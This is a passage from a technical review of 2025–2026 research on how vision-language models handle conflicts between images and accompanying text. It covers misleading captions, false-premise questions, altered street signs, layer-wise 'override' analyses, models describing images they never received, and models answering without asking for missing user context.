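The instructions also mattered. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8 percent when prompted over two calls to describe the picture and then use its best judgment, but 73.5 percent when prompted in a single call to list the evidence from the picture and the claims in the text separately before answering.

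The wording of the questions makes these results harder to interpret. One question asks what food is usually heated in a microwave, but the scoring treats "ice cream" as correct because the picture shows ice cream. "Leftovers" would be a reasonable answer to the question as written. The second step of the remedy includes an instruction to answer for this particular picture, not for what is typical. Some of the rise from 7.9 to 84.2 percent may therefore come from clarifying the question.

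The false text still lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy, which was 26.3 percent without it. On the ordinary photographs, it lowered accuracy from 64.0 to 39.1 percent. But GPT-5.1 did not simply defer to any text it received. A hedged version of the false sentence raised its accuracy on the odd pictures to 39.1 percent, and a less specific version raised it to 48.3 percent, while a true sentence lowered it to 17.8 percent. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature of the original sentences lowered accuracy so much.

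The 7.9 percent also depends on who wrote the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the text for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 percent on them with both the picture and the false text. These 100 pictures may have been somewhat easier, since GPT-5.1's descriptions, scored as answers without the false text, were correct 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 49.7 percent on all 499 odd pictures. That difference is too small to explain most of the rise.

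With the new text, the two-step remedy still helped GPT-5.1, which reached 85.0 percent. But it lowered the scores of Kimi K2.5 from 88 to 72 percent, Qwen3-VL Instruct from 84 to 68 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 89 to 85 percent. Chance could explain Gemini's drop in a sample of 100. Qwen3-VL Instruct also did worse with the remedy on the original text. Even a false sentence seems to help some models interpret the picture, perhaps because it names the general subject.

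Lai and Huang conclude that developers should choose between the two approaches using a small test set that matches their model and source of text. The remedy takes about one and a half times as long as a single call.

### False assumptions in the question

A question can itself contain the misleading claim, for example by asking what colour a dog's collar is when the dog has none. In *CAER* (2026), Liu, Cai and colleagues tested six open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on such questions. They asked two questions about each image, only one of which made a false assumption.

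When a question about an image contained a false assumption, InternVL3-8B corrected it in 22.4 percent of cases and accepted it in 74 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 63.4 percent and accepted 32.6 percent. For about half of the images, InternVL3-8B answered an ordinary question correctly but accepted the false assumption in the other question. This suggests that poor vision was not the main cause of its errors, although the two questions about an image may depend on different details.

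CAER adds a small network that compares the words of the question with the vectors from the image and estimates the probability of a conflict. If the probability is at least 50 percent, the network inserts eight learned vectors that lead the model to correct the question. Otherwise, it inserts eight different ones that lead to a normal answer. The model's own weights do not change. With CAER, all six models corrected more than 80 percent of the false assumptions.

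But accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by 5 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as slight and attribute it mainly to label errors, but it matters when most questions are ordinary. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 62.35 to 81.15 percent on questions with false assumptions and fell from 74.30 to 55.85 percent on ordinary ones. These changes almost cancel out in a test where half the questions contain a false assumption. If only one question in twenty did, overall accuracy would fall by about 17 points.

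Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's layers, did better than CAER on both kinds of question for all six models, but training took seven to eight times as long. It also reduced every model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Qwen3.5-9B's fell to 65.45 percent.

### Misleading writing in the scene

Text can also appear inside the image. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to estimate the coordinates of 5,111 scenes from photographs, and made four edited versions of each photograph. One version had the main signs removed. The other three had the writing replaced, one with text that suited the location, one with unrelated text, and one with text naming a place on another continent.

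A guess scores 100 at the exact location, and the score halves with every 139 km of error. The models averaged 47.1 with the original signs, 37.7 without them and 29.9 with the misleading place names. The median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with the misleading names.

Only part of this error came from following the false sign. The average error was 959 km higher with unrelated writing than with no signs, and 1,577 km higher with misleading place names. But the unrelated writing was not a neutral comparison, because it was deliberately in a different script, which could also suggest the wrong region.

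A more direct test is whether the guesses moved towards the place named on the sign. In the 1,732 scenes where the researchers could find coordinates for that place, 6.5 to 20.1 percent of guesses landed within 50 km of it, depending on the model. Every model's guesses moved closer on average, but only 45 to 61 percent of them moved closer at all, so a relatively small number of very large moves accounted for much of the average shift.

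A model that did better on the original photographs could still do worse on those with misleading signs. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored higher than the 30-billion-parameter version on the originals (42.8 to 38.9) but lower on the misleading ones (25.5 to 29.0). Warning models of possible conflicts in the prompt did not reliably help. The warning raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 14 to 49 percent, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 33 to 19 percent. Neither model improved at both detecting the conflict and estimating the location.

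The original signs helped all 20 models. Models scored highest on unedited scenes whose signs identified a specific place, and their scores fell most when those scenes were edited. A model trained to ignore signs would resist the misleading ones but score about 9 points lower on unedited photographs. Even genuine signs need to be read in context. "Holland" on a shopfront might suggest the Netherlands, while the surrounding street shows that the photograph was taken in Holland, Michigan.

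### When following the text is right

A model should often trust text over an image when the image is poor and the text comes from a reliable record. Suppose a model reads a blurred medicine label as 50 mg, but the pharmacy's record lists 5 mg. Assume these are the only possible doses and are equally likely beforehand. If the model reads labels this blurred correctly 60 percent of the time and the record is right 99.5 percent of the time, the odds favour 5 mg by about 133 to 1, so the model should follow the record.

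If the photograph is sharp and the model reads such labels correctly 99.9 percent of the time, the same calculation gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of 50 mg. The remaining 17 percent chance of error is far too high for a decision about a dose, so the system should report the disagreement and ask someone to check. When a sharp photograph contradicts a reliable record, someone may also have photographed the wrong bottle. The label and the record could then both be correct, and choosing between them would be a mistake.

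Text can also affect how a model should interpret a picture. For example, a note that a photograph was taken under yellow light changes what its colours imply about the object. If the model sees the note only after describing the object, as in the two-step remedy, it could produce a confident but wrong description, which it is then told to trust in the second step.

To handle poor pictures, the two-step remedy tells the model to trust the description when its stated confidence is above 0.7 and allows it to fall back on the text when the confidence is below 0.4. This rule had little chance to help in the test, because Lai and Huang treated the picture as correct by design and did not vary its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence was also mostly high. When Lai and Huang simulated a switch back to the single-call answer at low confidence, moving the cut-off between 0 and 0.85 made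 almost no difference to the model's accuracy. They acknowledge that blurred or deceptive pictures may call for a different response, such as asking the user or reporting the conflict.

A better test of reliability weighting would be to blur the picture in steps and tell the model how often the accompanying record is correct. The evaluator could then check whether the answer changes at about the point where the record becomes more reliable than the model's reading of the picture.

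## Where inside the model is such a disagreement settled?

When a model repeats a false caption instead of reporting what the picture shows, we can't tell from its answer how the error arose. The encoder may have missed the relevant detail. The image tokens may have held the detail, but it never reached the last token, where the model forms its answer. Or the model may have reached the answer shown in the image partway through its layers and then replaced it with the caption's. A better encoder would help only if the original encoder missed the detail.

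### Reading an answer at every layer

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same steps to the vector after any earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

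Suppose a photograph shows a red car, the caption describes a blue one, and the model answers "blue". Researchers could combine the readout with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect "red" in the vectors of the image tokens. Each explanation predicts a different pair of results from the readout and the probe.

| Explanation | Probe finds red in the image tokens | "Red" leads at the last token in the middle layers |
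|---|---|---|
| The encoder missed the colour | No | No |
| The colour never reached the last token | Yes | No |
| Later layers overrode the colour | Yes | Yes |

Real readouts are less clear-cut. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, the logit lens shows what information a vector contains, not what the model uses, and information that later layers depend on may not appear among the top words. Readouts of image tokens are especially unreliable. *LatentLens* (2026) found that they can show a plausible next word instead of what the token encodes. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image tokens in late layers read out as commas and articles, but as "bench" and "refrigerator" after the researchers removed a component associated with text. A readout without "red" is therefore weak evidence that the colour information is gone.

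### Whether the detail was there

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's image tokens contain the detail needed to answer a question it gets wrong. They asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, with no misleading text. For each error, they used a probe to check whether the image tokens contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. The probe found both in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

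Because a probe can make mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound, using pictures in which the object was harder to see, for example because of blurring:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − (probe's miss rate on original pictures ÷ its miss rate on degraded pictures)

For example, if the probe finds nothing in 20 percent of errors with the original pictures and 80 percent with the degraded ones, the bound is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent. The measured results gave bounds of 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. Both depend on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the picture is degraded.

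In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models of up to 72 billion parameters recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, whose colour conflicts with prior knowledge rather than with a caption. Probes identified the colour shown almost equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". How strongly the model encoded that colour predicted whether it would answer correctly barely better than chance, with a score of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

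Poor encoding therefore probably does not explain most of these models' errors about simple attributes. The results are less informative about small print or fine texture, because an encoder can lose those details before they reach the language model.

Visual information can also get lost between the image tokens and the last token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced its route by copying vectors from one run of a model into another. The information passed through the text tokens on its way to the last token when the question was about how objects relate, but not when the task was to recognise an object. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) disabled 50 attention heads that contribute strongly to vision, and the model then wrote captions that relied heavily on generic language. A breakdown in transfer can produce the same text-driven answers as an override,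 so the final output doesn't show which one occurred.

### A visual answer that fades

In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report evidence of an override. They built Conflict-VQA, a set of 5,969 questions about object presence, colour, other attributes, counts, positions and activities. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an accurate description of the photograph and a nearly identical one containing a false claim. In one example, the false description changes a man's hair from grey to blond. Two researchers checked every item.

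To study how a model resolves the conflict, Li and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly five times out of five with the accurate description. This left 1,212 questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2,506 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL-8B. They say this filter rules out errors of basic perception, but a model could pass it by copying the answer from the accurate description. Testing each model with the picture alone would have been a better check.

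At each layer, they compared the probabilities of the two competing answers:

log ratio = log (probability of the visual answer ÷ probability of the textual answer)

A positive value means the visual answer is ahead. In LLaVA-1.6-7B's failures, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones, a pattern the researchers call late-layer textual override. In one case, the image shows a yellow banana beside brown doughnuts, and the text says the banana is brown. "Yellow" reached first place by layers 19 to 21, but then "brown" replaced it and "yellow" fell to about tenth.

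The researchers also located the layer after which the readout changed most abruptly, and compared the average log ratio before and after it. The ratio moved towards text in 85 percent of failures. It moved towards vision in 89 percent of correct answers given despite the false description, and 91 percent of those given with the accurate one. All three percentages come from LLaVA-1.6-7B alone.

The contrast between 85 and 89 percent arises partly because the researchers defined failures as cases that end with the textual answer ahead, and successes as cases that end with the visual answer ahead. If the two answers start roughly level, failures will shift towards text and successes towards vision, even if the model never favoured the visual answer in the failures.

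The positive ratio in the middle layers of the failures is better evidence of an override, but it does not show that the visual answer ranked first among all possible answers. Probabilities of 0.002 for "yellow" and 0.001 for "brown" give the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.3. The banana case shows that a visual answer can rank first and then fall behind, but the average does not show how often this happens.

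One experiment suggests that late reversals can also occur without false text, such as a misleading caption. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to judge which numbered dot a line would hit. The correct digit, 1, reached a probability of about 0.4 to 0.5 in layers 35 to 45 of 64. The researchers supplied four different openings for the answer, and with two of them, later layers replaced the 1 with 5, which matches what people report. Each opening was tested in only ten trials.

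### Restoring the earlier answer

Li and colleagues used the pattern to design Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD), a correction that requires no further training. It runs for every token of the answer.

1. Read out the word probabilities at each layer and find where their entropy drops most, usually 25 to 40 percent of the way through the model. Earlier readouts are too spread out to be useful.
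2. From that point on, find the transition layer, after which the probabilities change most.
3. Take the top word at the transition layer and divide its final probability by its probability there. The result, capped at 1, is the word's retention.
4. Multiply the word's probability at the transition layer by 1 minus its retention. This gives the correction weight.
5. Blend the two sets of logits:

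corrected logits = (1 − weight) × final logits + weight × transition-layer logits

Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 0.6 at the transition layer and 0.15 at the end. Its retention is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25, and the correction weight is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.45. The weight equals the drop in probability, 0.6 − 0.15, and is zero if the probability did not fall.

The correction does not always change the answer. If "brown" rises from 0.2 at the transition layer to 0.8 at the end, the final odds favour it over "yellow" by 5.3 to 1. The blend reduces this to about 1.5 to 1, so "brown" still wins. If "brown" had only 0.05 at the transition layer, the blend would favour "yellow" by about 1.2 to 1.

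The table shows accuracy when each model always chose its most probable next token. PhD-icc is a set of yes-or-no questions with false accompanying text.

| Model | Conflict-VQA, before (%) | Conflict-VQA, after (%) | PhD-icc, before (%) | PhD-icc, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 39.6 | 44.1 | 41.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.2 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.4 | 49.5 | 28.2 | 36.5 |
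| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6 | 77.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

The largest gain was 9.4 points, for InstructBLIP on PhD-icc when it sampled tokens at random. The strongest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained the least in the table.

Some of these gains probably came from fixing errors that the false text had not caused. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 38.7 percent on Conflict-VQA with the accurate descriptions, and the false ones lowered its score by only 2.5 points. CALRD raised it by 5.7 points, more than twice that drop.

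On ordinary tasks, CALRD improved every model's score on POPE, the older test of object hallucination, by 0.3 to 5.4 points. On CHAIR, which counts objects in captions that are absent from the picture, the only result that worsened was for LLaVA-1.6-7B with random sampling, where the share of object mentions that were false rose from 10.5 to 11.5 percent. Neither test shows whether the correction harms reasoning or makes a model reject accurate text.

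An earlier remedy, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on both the original picture and a distorted copy, then lowers the scores of words that score highly with the distorted copy. If "brown" becomes more likely when the picture is distorted, the model is probably relying on the text or prior knowledge for that word. With random sampling, VCD raised Conflict-VQA scores by about 2 to 4 points for four of the five models and lowered InstructBLIP's by 1. CALRD scored higher than VCD for all five. It also took 19.8 milliseconds per token on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 29.8 for VCD and 18.3 without any correction.

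### Which components cause the override

CALRD's gains do not prove that late layers caused the failures, since blending in an earlier layer could help for other reasons. A causal test has to change a particular component and check whether the answer changes. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used such tests on models that generate text and traced failures in combining text and vision to middle and late layers.

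In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested individual attention heads in five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model twice on the same picture, once with a question that made a false assumption and once with a neutral question. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the neutral run into the false-assumption run. A head had been driving the error if this made the false answer less likely, and counteracting it if the false answer became more likely.

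The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total influence as the resisting heads, and their influence was spread more widely. Both kinds were mostly in the middle and deep layers. Disabling the main driving heads as a group limits the compensation by other heads that Kim and colleagues observed. Doing so reduced the rate of false answers from 69.0 to 42.9 percent in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8 to 22.5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Disabling resisting heads raised the rate in every model, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

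As a practical remedy, Jiang and colleagues disabled the driving heads only when a detector signalled a conflict. Three models lost less than 2 points of accuracy on neutral questions. LLaVA-7B's false answers fell from 86.4 to 67.6 percent, but so did its accuracy on neutral questions, from 63.4 to 56.9 percent. VCD was less reliable on the same test, reducing false answers for two models and increasing them for three.

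Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (*CRAFT*, 2026) found similar heads in models that answer questions about medical images. In Hulu-Med 4B, the heads that made the model follow misleading text were in layers 12 to 22, while individual heads in the deepest layers, 32 to 35, had almost no effect. A version of the logit lens that learns a separate adjustment for each layer showed the model's preference changing from the right answer to the wrong one between layers 18 and 25. This supports the idea that a model can lose a correct answer, but calling the cause "late-layer" is misleading for this model.

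Probes could detect the conflict by layers 17 to 21, but their predictions of whether the model would follow the text were most accurate 3 to 5 layers later. Disabling the heads weakened the signal that predicted failure, but the conflict remained just as easy to detect. The heads therefore seem to affect how the model responds to a conflict more than whether it detects one.

On a set of radiology questions, Hulu-Med 4B followed misleading text placed before the question 44.6 percent of the time. Disabling these heads reduced that to 14.4 percent, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 40.8 percent. When the text came immediately before the answer, the model followed it 98.2 percent of the time, and still did so 70.3 percent of the time with the selected heads disabled. Other components must therefore contribute, especially when the false claim is close to the answer.

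### When the picture wins

Later layers do not always favour text or prior knowledge. The readouts by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed the reverse of the order seen in Conflict-VQA failures. For questions about colour, the visual answer typically overtook the one from prior knowledge 36 to 71 percent of the way through the model. Zhang and colleagues also saw the leading answer switch back and forth when a model was near its balance point, so the lead can change more than once.

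Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then copied vectors from a run with an image of a yellow banana into a run with an image of a blue one. Replacing every token's vector at a layer near the crossover changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60 to 84 percent of cases, mostly because of the image tokens. Replacing only the last token's vector changed it in 0 to 1 percent. The answer therefore still depended on the image tokens at that layer. But replacing all the image tokens' vectors is much like showing the model a different picture, so the test does not establish that the conflict is settled there. Changing the vectors at early layers improved accuracy by up to 3.8 points, more than changing them at the crossover did.

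Larger models in this study often followed the picture more reliably. Qwen2-VL did so 75 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 96 percent at 72 billion. Most of the other causal evidence comes from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, and these methods require access to a model's internal vectors. It is therefore unknown how often such overrides occur in the strongest commercial models.

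An answer taken from the picture can also override the correct one. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. Accuracy was 92 to 96 percent when the picture showed the usual colour, but 18 to 56 percent when it showed the altered one.

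When the models answered correctly, they relied on a small set of heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Disabling these heads changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those about the colour shown. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need these heads to override it with prior knowledge.

The researchers chose the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, which may partly explain the imbalance. When they instead chose heads by comparing two pictures with the same question, disabling those heads changed up to 40.6 percent of the visual answers, which was still below the range for answers from prior knowledge.

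These models were ignoring knowledge from training rather than accurate text in the prompt, but the result exposes a risk in CALRD. Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.6 in the middle layers before a model correctly answers that strawberries are usually red. CALRD would push the answer back towards "blue", because it restores a confident earlier prediction without checking whether the question is about the picture.

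## Does a system notice when it lacks the context it needs?

Sometimes neither the picture nor its caption contains the fact needed to decide the answer, and nothing in the input contradicts a guess. When the caption contradicts the picture, the model can at least compare the two.

Suppose someone asks a medical AI app on their phone whether a mole looks dangerous. The photograph may fail to upload, so the model receives only the question and the user would need to send the photograph again. The photograph may arrive but be too blurred to show the mole's edge, so the user would need to take a better one. Or the photograph may be sharp, but the user hasn't mentioned that two close relatives had melanoma and would need to answer a question about their family.

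Some of these gaps are easier to detect than others. Ordinary software can count attachments before the model runs. Whether a photograph is too blurred depends on the question, since a blurred picture of a mole may still show that it is on an arm. An unstated family history leaves no trace in the input, so the model must have learned in training that family history matters and must detect that it is missing.

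### Why models fill the gap

Training does little to make a model report that something is missing. Most training examples that ask about a picture include the picture and an answer describing it. The model is therefore more likely to write "The X-ray shows" than "I don't see an X-ray", even when it received no X-ray.

Rewarding correct answers can strengthen the habit, because when errors carry no penalty, even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining to answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models also learn to ignore the image when they can reach the right answer more easily from prior knowledge. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it by changing how a model is trained.

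### Describing images that nobody sent

In the same study, published in March 2026, the researchers sent models 200 questions about pictures but left out the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical scans, licence plates and paintings. The researchers gave the models no other instructions and didn't tell them that a picture was missing. GPT-5 then classified each response as a mirage, the paper's term for a confident description of a nonexistent image, unless the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

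The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 percent of the time on average across the categories. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100 percent when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Asked about the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from an MRI scan it had not received. The measure is somewhat loose, because a response that gave confident general advice without describing an image would also count as a mirage.

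Models acknowledged the missing picture more often in their chat interfaces than through the API, which other software uses to call a model. That difference largely disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. An app that adds this statement automatically could therefore make a failed upload harder for the model to detect.

The researchers used this kind of false statement to test Gemini 3 Pro on five types of medical image: moles, heart tracings, brain MRIs, chest X-rays and pathology slides. For each type, they asked 200 times for a description and a final diagnosis. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered normal results and responses with no diagnosis. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. The request for a diagnosis may have encouraged answers that named a disease, and laboratories usually prepare pathology slides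 because someone already suspects disease. Even so, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive an alarming diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six published benchmarks, three medical and three general. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80 percent of their original scores on average. Guessing inflates these percentages, especially on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with only yes-or-no questions.

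The paper gives enough detail to correct for guessing on two medical benchmarks with five options per question. The last column shows how much of the score above chance remained without the images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Share kept above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 57 |
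| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 31 |

Asadi and colleagues state that every model scored more points without the images than it gained from having them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on either benchmark. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1 percent without images and gained 36.7 points with them. It had the highest scores of any model with the images and the lowest without them, so it clearly relied on the images.

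These scores are also weak evidence of whether the models noticed that the images were missing. The prompts for both benchmarks told the model that it must select exactly one answer, so replying "there is no image" would have counted as wrong. The 200 open-ended questions are better evidence.

### What the models used instead

GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without their images, and it scored lower when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, it scored higher without this notice in 23 of 30 categories and lower in 5. The researchers conclude that a model that behaves as if an image exists uses patterns it doesn't use when openly guessing. If so, developers who try to remove guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss many of them. But the notice also asked the model to explain its choice,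 which may have affected the scores. The researchers did not examine the model's internal activity.

Memory of the tests may also have contributed. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had seen the benchmark's questions or their typical patterns in training. Such patterns can be enough to score well. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, with the images removed. On questions held out for testing, it beat all the large multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the answers can be inferred from the text of the questions, but it does not show that the larger models ignored the X-rays when they had them.

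Asadi and colleagues report that reasoning written without images was not noticeably different from reasoning written with them. Many of their examples are convincing, but their methods section doesn't describe any measurement of the similarity or any test of whether readers could tell the two apart. The examples do show that a model can give detailed visual reasoning for an answer when it had no image. A doctor therefore cannot treat such an explanation as proof that the model used the scan.

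To compare models more fairly, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4 percent of these correctly, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The filter probably removed too many questions. Three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49 percent of questions, including some they could have answered from the image. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

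### Looking for unused images inside the model

If a model describes an image that nobody sent, it has invented the description. It is much harder to tell whether a model that did receive an image used it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal vectors of open models.

The researchers first labelled responses by running each question with and without its image. They called the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words. If the response without the image stated that the model couldn't answer, they labelled the response with the image as not a mirage. They set aside most other cases as ambiguous.

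This label is a proxy, because the text of a response doesn't show whether the model used the image. Suppose a model examines an X-ray and concludes that the heart is normal. If it would also have guessed "normal heart" without the X-ray, the response counts as mirage-like even though the model used the image. The label can also miss a response that ignored the image, because a model may admit that it can't answer when the image is missing but ignore the image when it is there.

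The researchers trained probes to predict this label from the internal vectors. To keep the probes from relying on the topic of the question, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where different wordings about the same image produced different labels. They also trained a classifier on the text of the responses alone. The table gives accuracy for vectors from the main stream of information between layers. Chance accuracy for the probes is 50 percent.

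| Model and benchmark | Text-only classifier (%) | Probe on the run with the image (%) | Probe on the difference between runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

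The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may be detecting repeated wording. It compares the model's vectors with and without the image, and the label comes from comparing the responses in the same two runs. If the two responses use nearly the same words, their vectors will probably be similar too. The middle column is better evidence, but it shows only a modest advantage over the text in several rows.

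Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer directly from clues in the question, or it may form an internal representation of a false image and answer from that. The second would explain why probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. Developers would not prevent false images by rewriting questions to remove clues. The proposal is still a hypothesis, since the researchers did not alter the internal vectors to see whether the responses changed.

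### Facts about the user that nobody stated

Even a clear picture can fail to show who is asking about it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* with MPS-Bench, a benchmark of 5,181 scenarios based on 584 photographs. Each scenario has a question and a user profile that the model does not receive. The paper reports 12 hidden attributes but lists 13: age, gender, marital status, profession, finances, education, health, emotional state, disability, religion, cultural background, substance use and location.

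In one scenario, a user asks how to inspect a buzzing electrical outlet safely. The user's hidden profile describes a 78-year-old woman with shaky hands and mental fog who lives far from emergency help. Instructions for removing the cover might be suitable for an experienced adult but could kill her.

The eight models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B, answered without asking for more information in 86 to 99 percent of cases. Models that reasoned at length were no better at identifying missing information. All eight scored higher with the profile, and without it none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any of the 12 subject areas, such as health or finance.

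Part of this gap comes from the scoring itself. An answer that mentions no detail about the user can score only 1 for personalisation. If a model gave the woman a warm, sensible warning that would suit anyone, the warning would score about 2 for recognising the risk, 4 for empathy, 1 for personalisation, 2 for reasoning and 3 for offering a way to safety, an average of 2.4. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to consider the user's background, so the improvement does not come only from the extra facts.

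Every profile in the benchmark describes someone for whom a general answer could be dangerous, so a model that questioned every user would look ideal, even though many real users would find the questions pointless. The benchmark therefore can't establish how often models should ask for context, though the high rate of direct answers does show that these models seldom ask.

### How the mood of a picture affects caution

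Sun and colleagues labelled each photograph and question as positive, neutral or negative in tone. For every model, safety scores changed more with the photograph's tone than with the question's. Negative photographs raised the scores whatever the question's tone. They conclude that a cheerful picture can weaken a model's reaction to worrying words, an effect they call visual dominance.

However, the comparison is uneven. Each photograph came with questions in all three tones, so the tone of the text could change while the scene stayed the same. Changing the tone of the photograph meant using a different photograph, often with different hazards, which could account for part of the larger effect.

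A second experiment gave two Gemma 3 models 2,000 pairs of inputs with the same text but different images. The researchers measured whether the start of each answer leaned towards caution or compliance, then copied vectors between the two runs in each pair to trace how the image affected that leaning. The image influenced the text tokens in the early and middle layers, and the last token then drew on those text tokens more than on the image directly. The experiment shows where in the model an image affects caution, but it doesn't separate tone from other content either.

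The researchers argue that late corrections are therefore unreliable, and propose to decide before the model answers whether it needs to know more. Their method, PRISM, uses existing encoders to produce one vector for the image and one for the question. Two small networks then let each vector adjust the other:

adjusted image vector = (1 + scale) × image vector + shift

The scale and shift come from the question, and the same formula adjusts the question's vector using the image. The words "Can I eat this?" can therefore increase the importance of nuts in the picture. A final network estimates the probability that an answer would be unsafe without more information about the user. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the system defers, meaning it asks for context before answering. Only 10 to 20 million parameters need training.

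In a test on 1,080 pairs of images and questions, half of which called for deferral, PRISM's best version had an AUC of 0.978. This means that, given one random pair that needed deferral and one that didn't, it rated the first as riskier 97.8 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, when prompted to make the same judgment, had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82. PRISM was trained on about 12,000 examples made from other images by a process similar to the one used for the test, so it may partly have learned to recognize how risky questions are worded in such examples. How well it would work on real users' questions is unknown.

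### The patient who misses appointments

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual errors in medical AI, which are outputs that look appropriate given the patient's record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. According to the paper, these errors commonly occur when a model has learned from hospitals or populations unlike the one where it is used, or from textbooks and exam questions that leave out the complications of real care.

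In one example, a patient comes to an emergency department with severe symptoms. The record shows frequent missed check-ups and a referral to a cancer specialist that the patient never followed up. The obvious response, reminding the patient to book the appointment, may not help if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no transport or childcare, or can't take time off work. None of this appears in the record.

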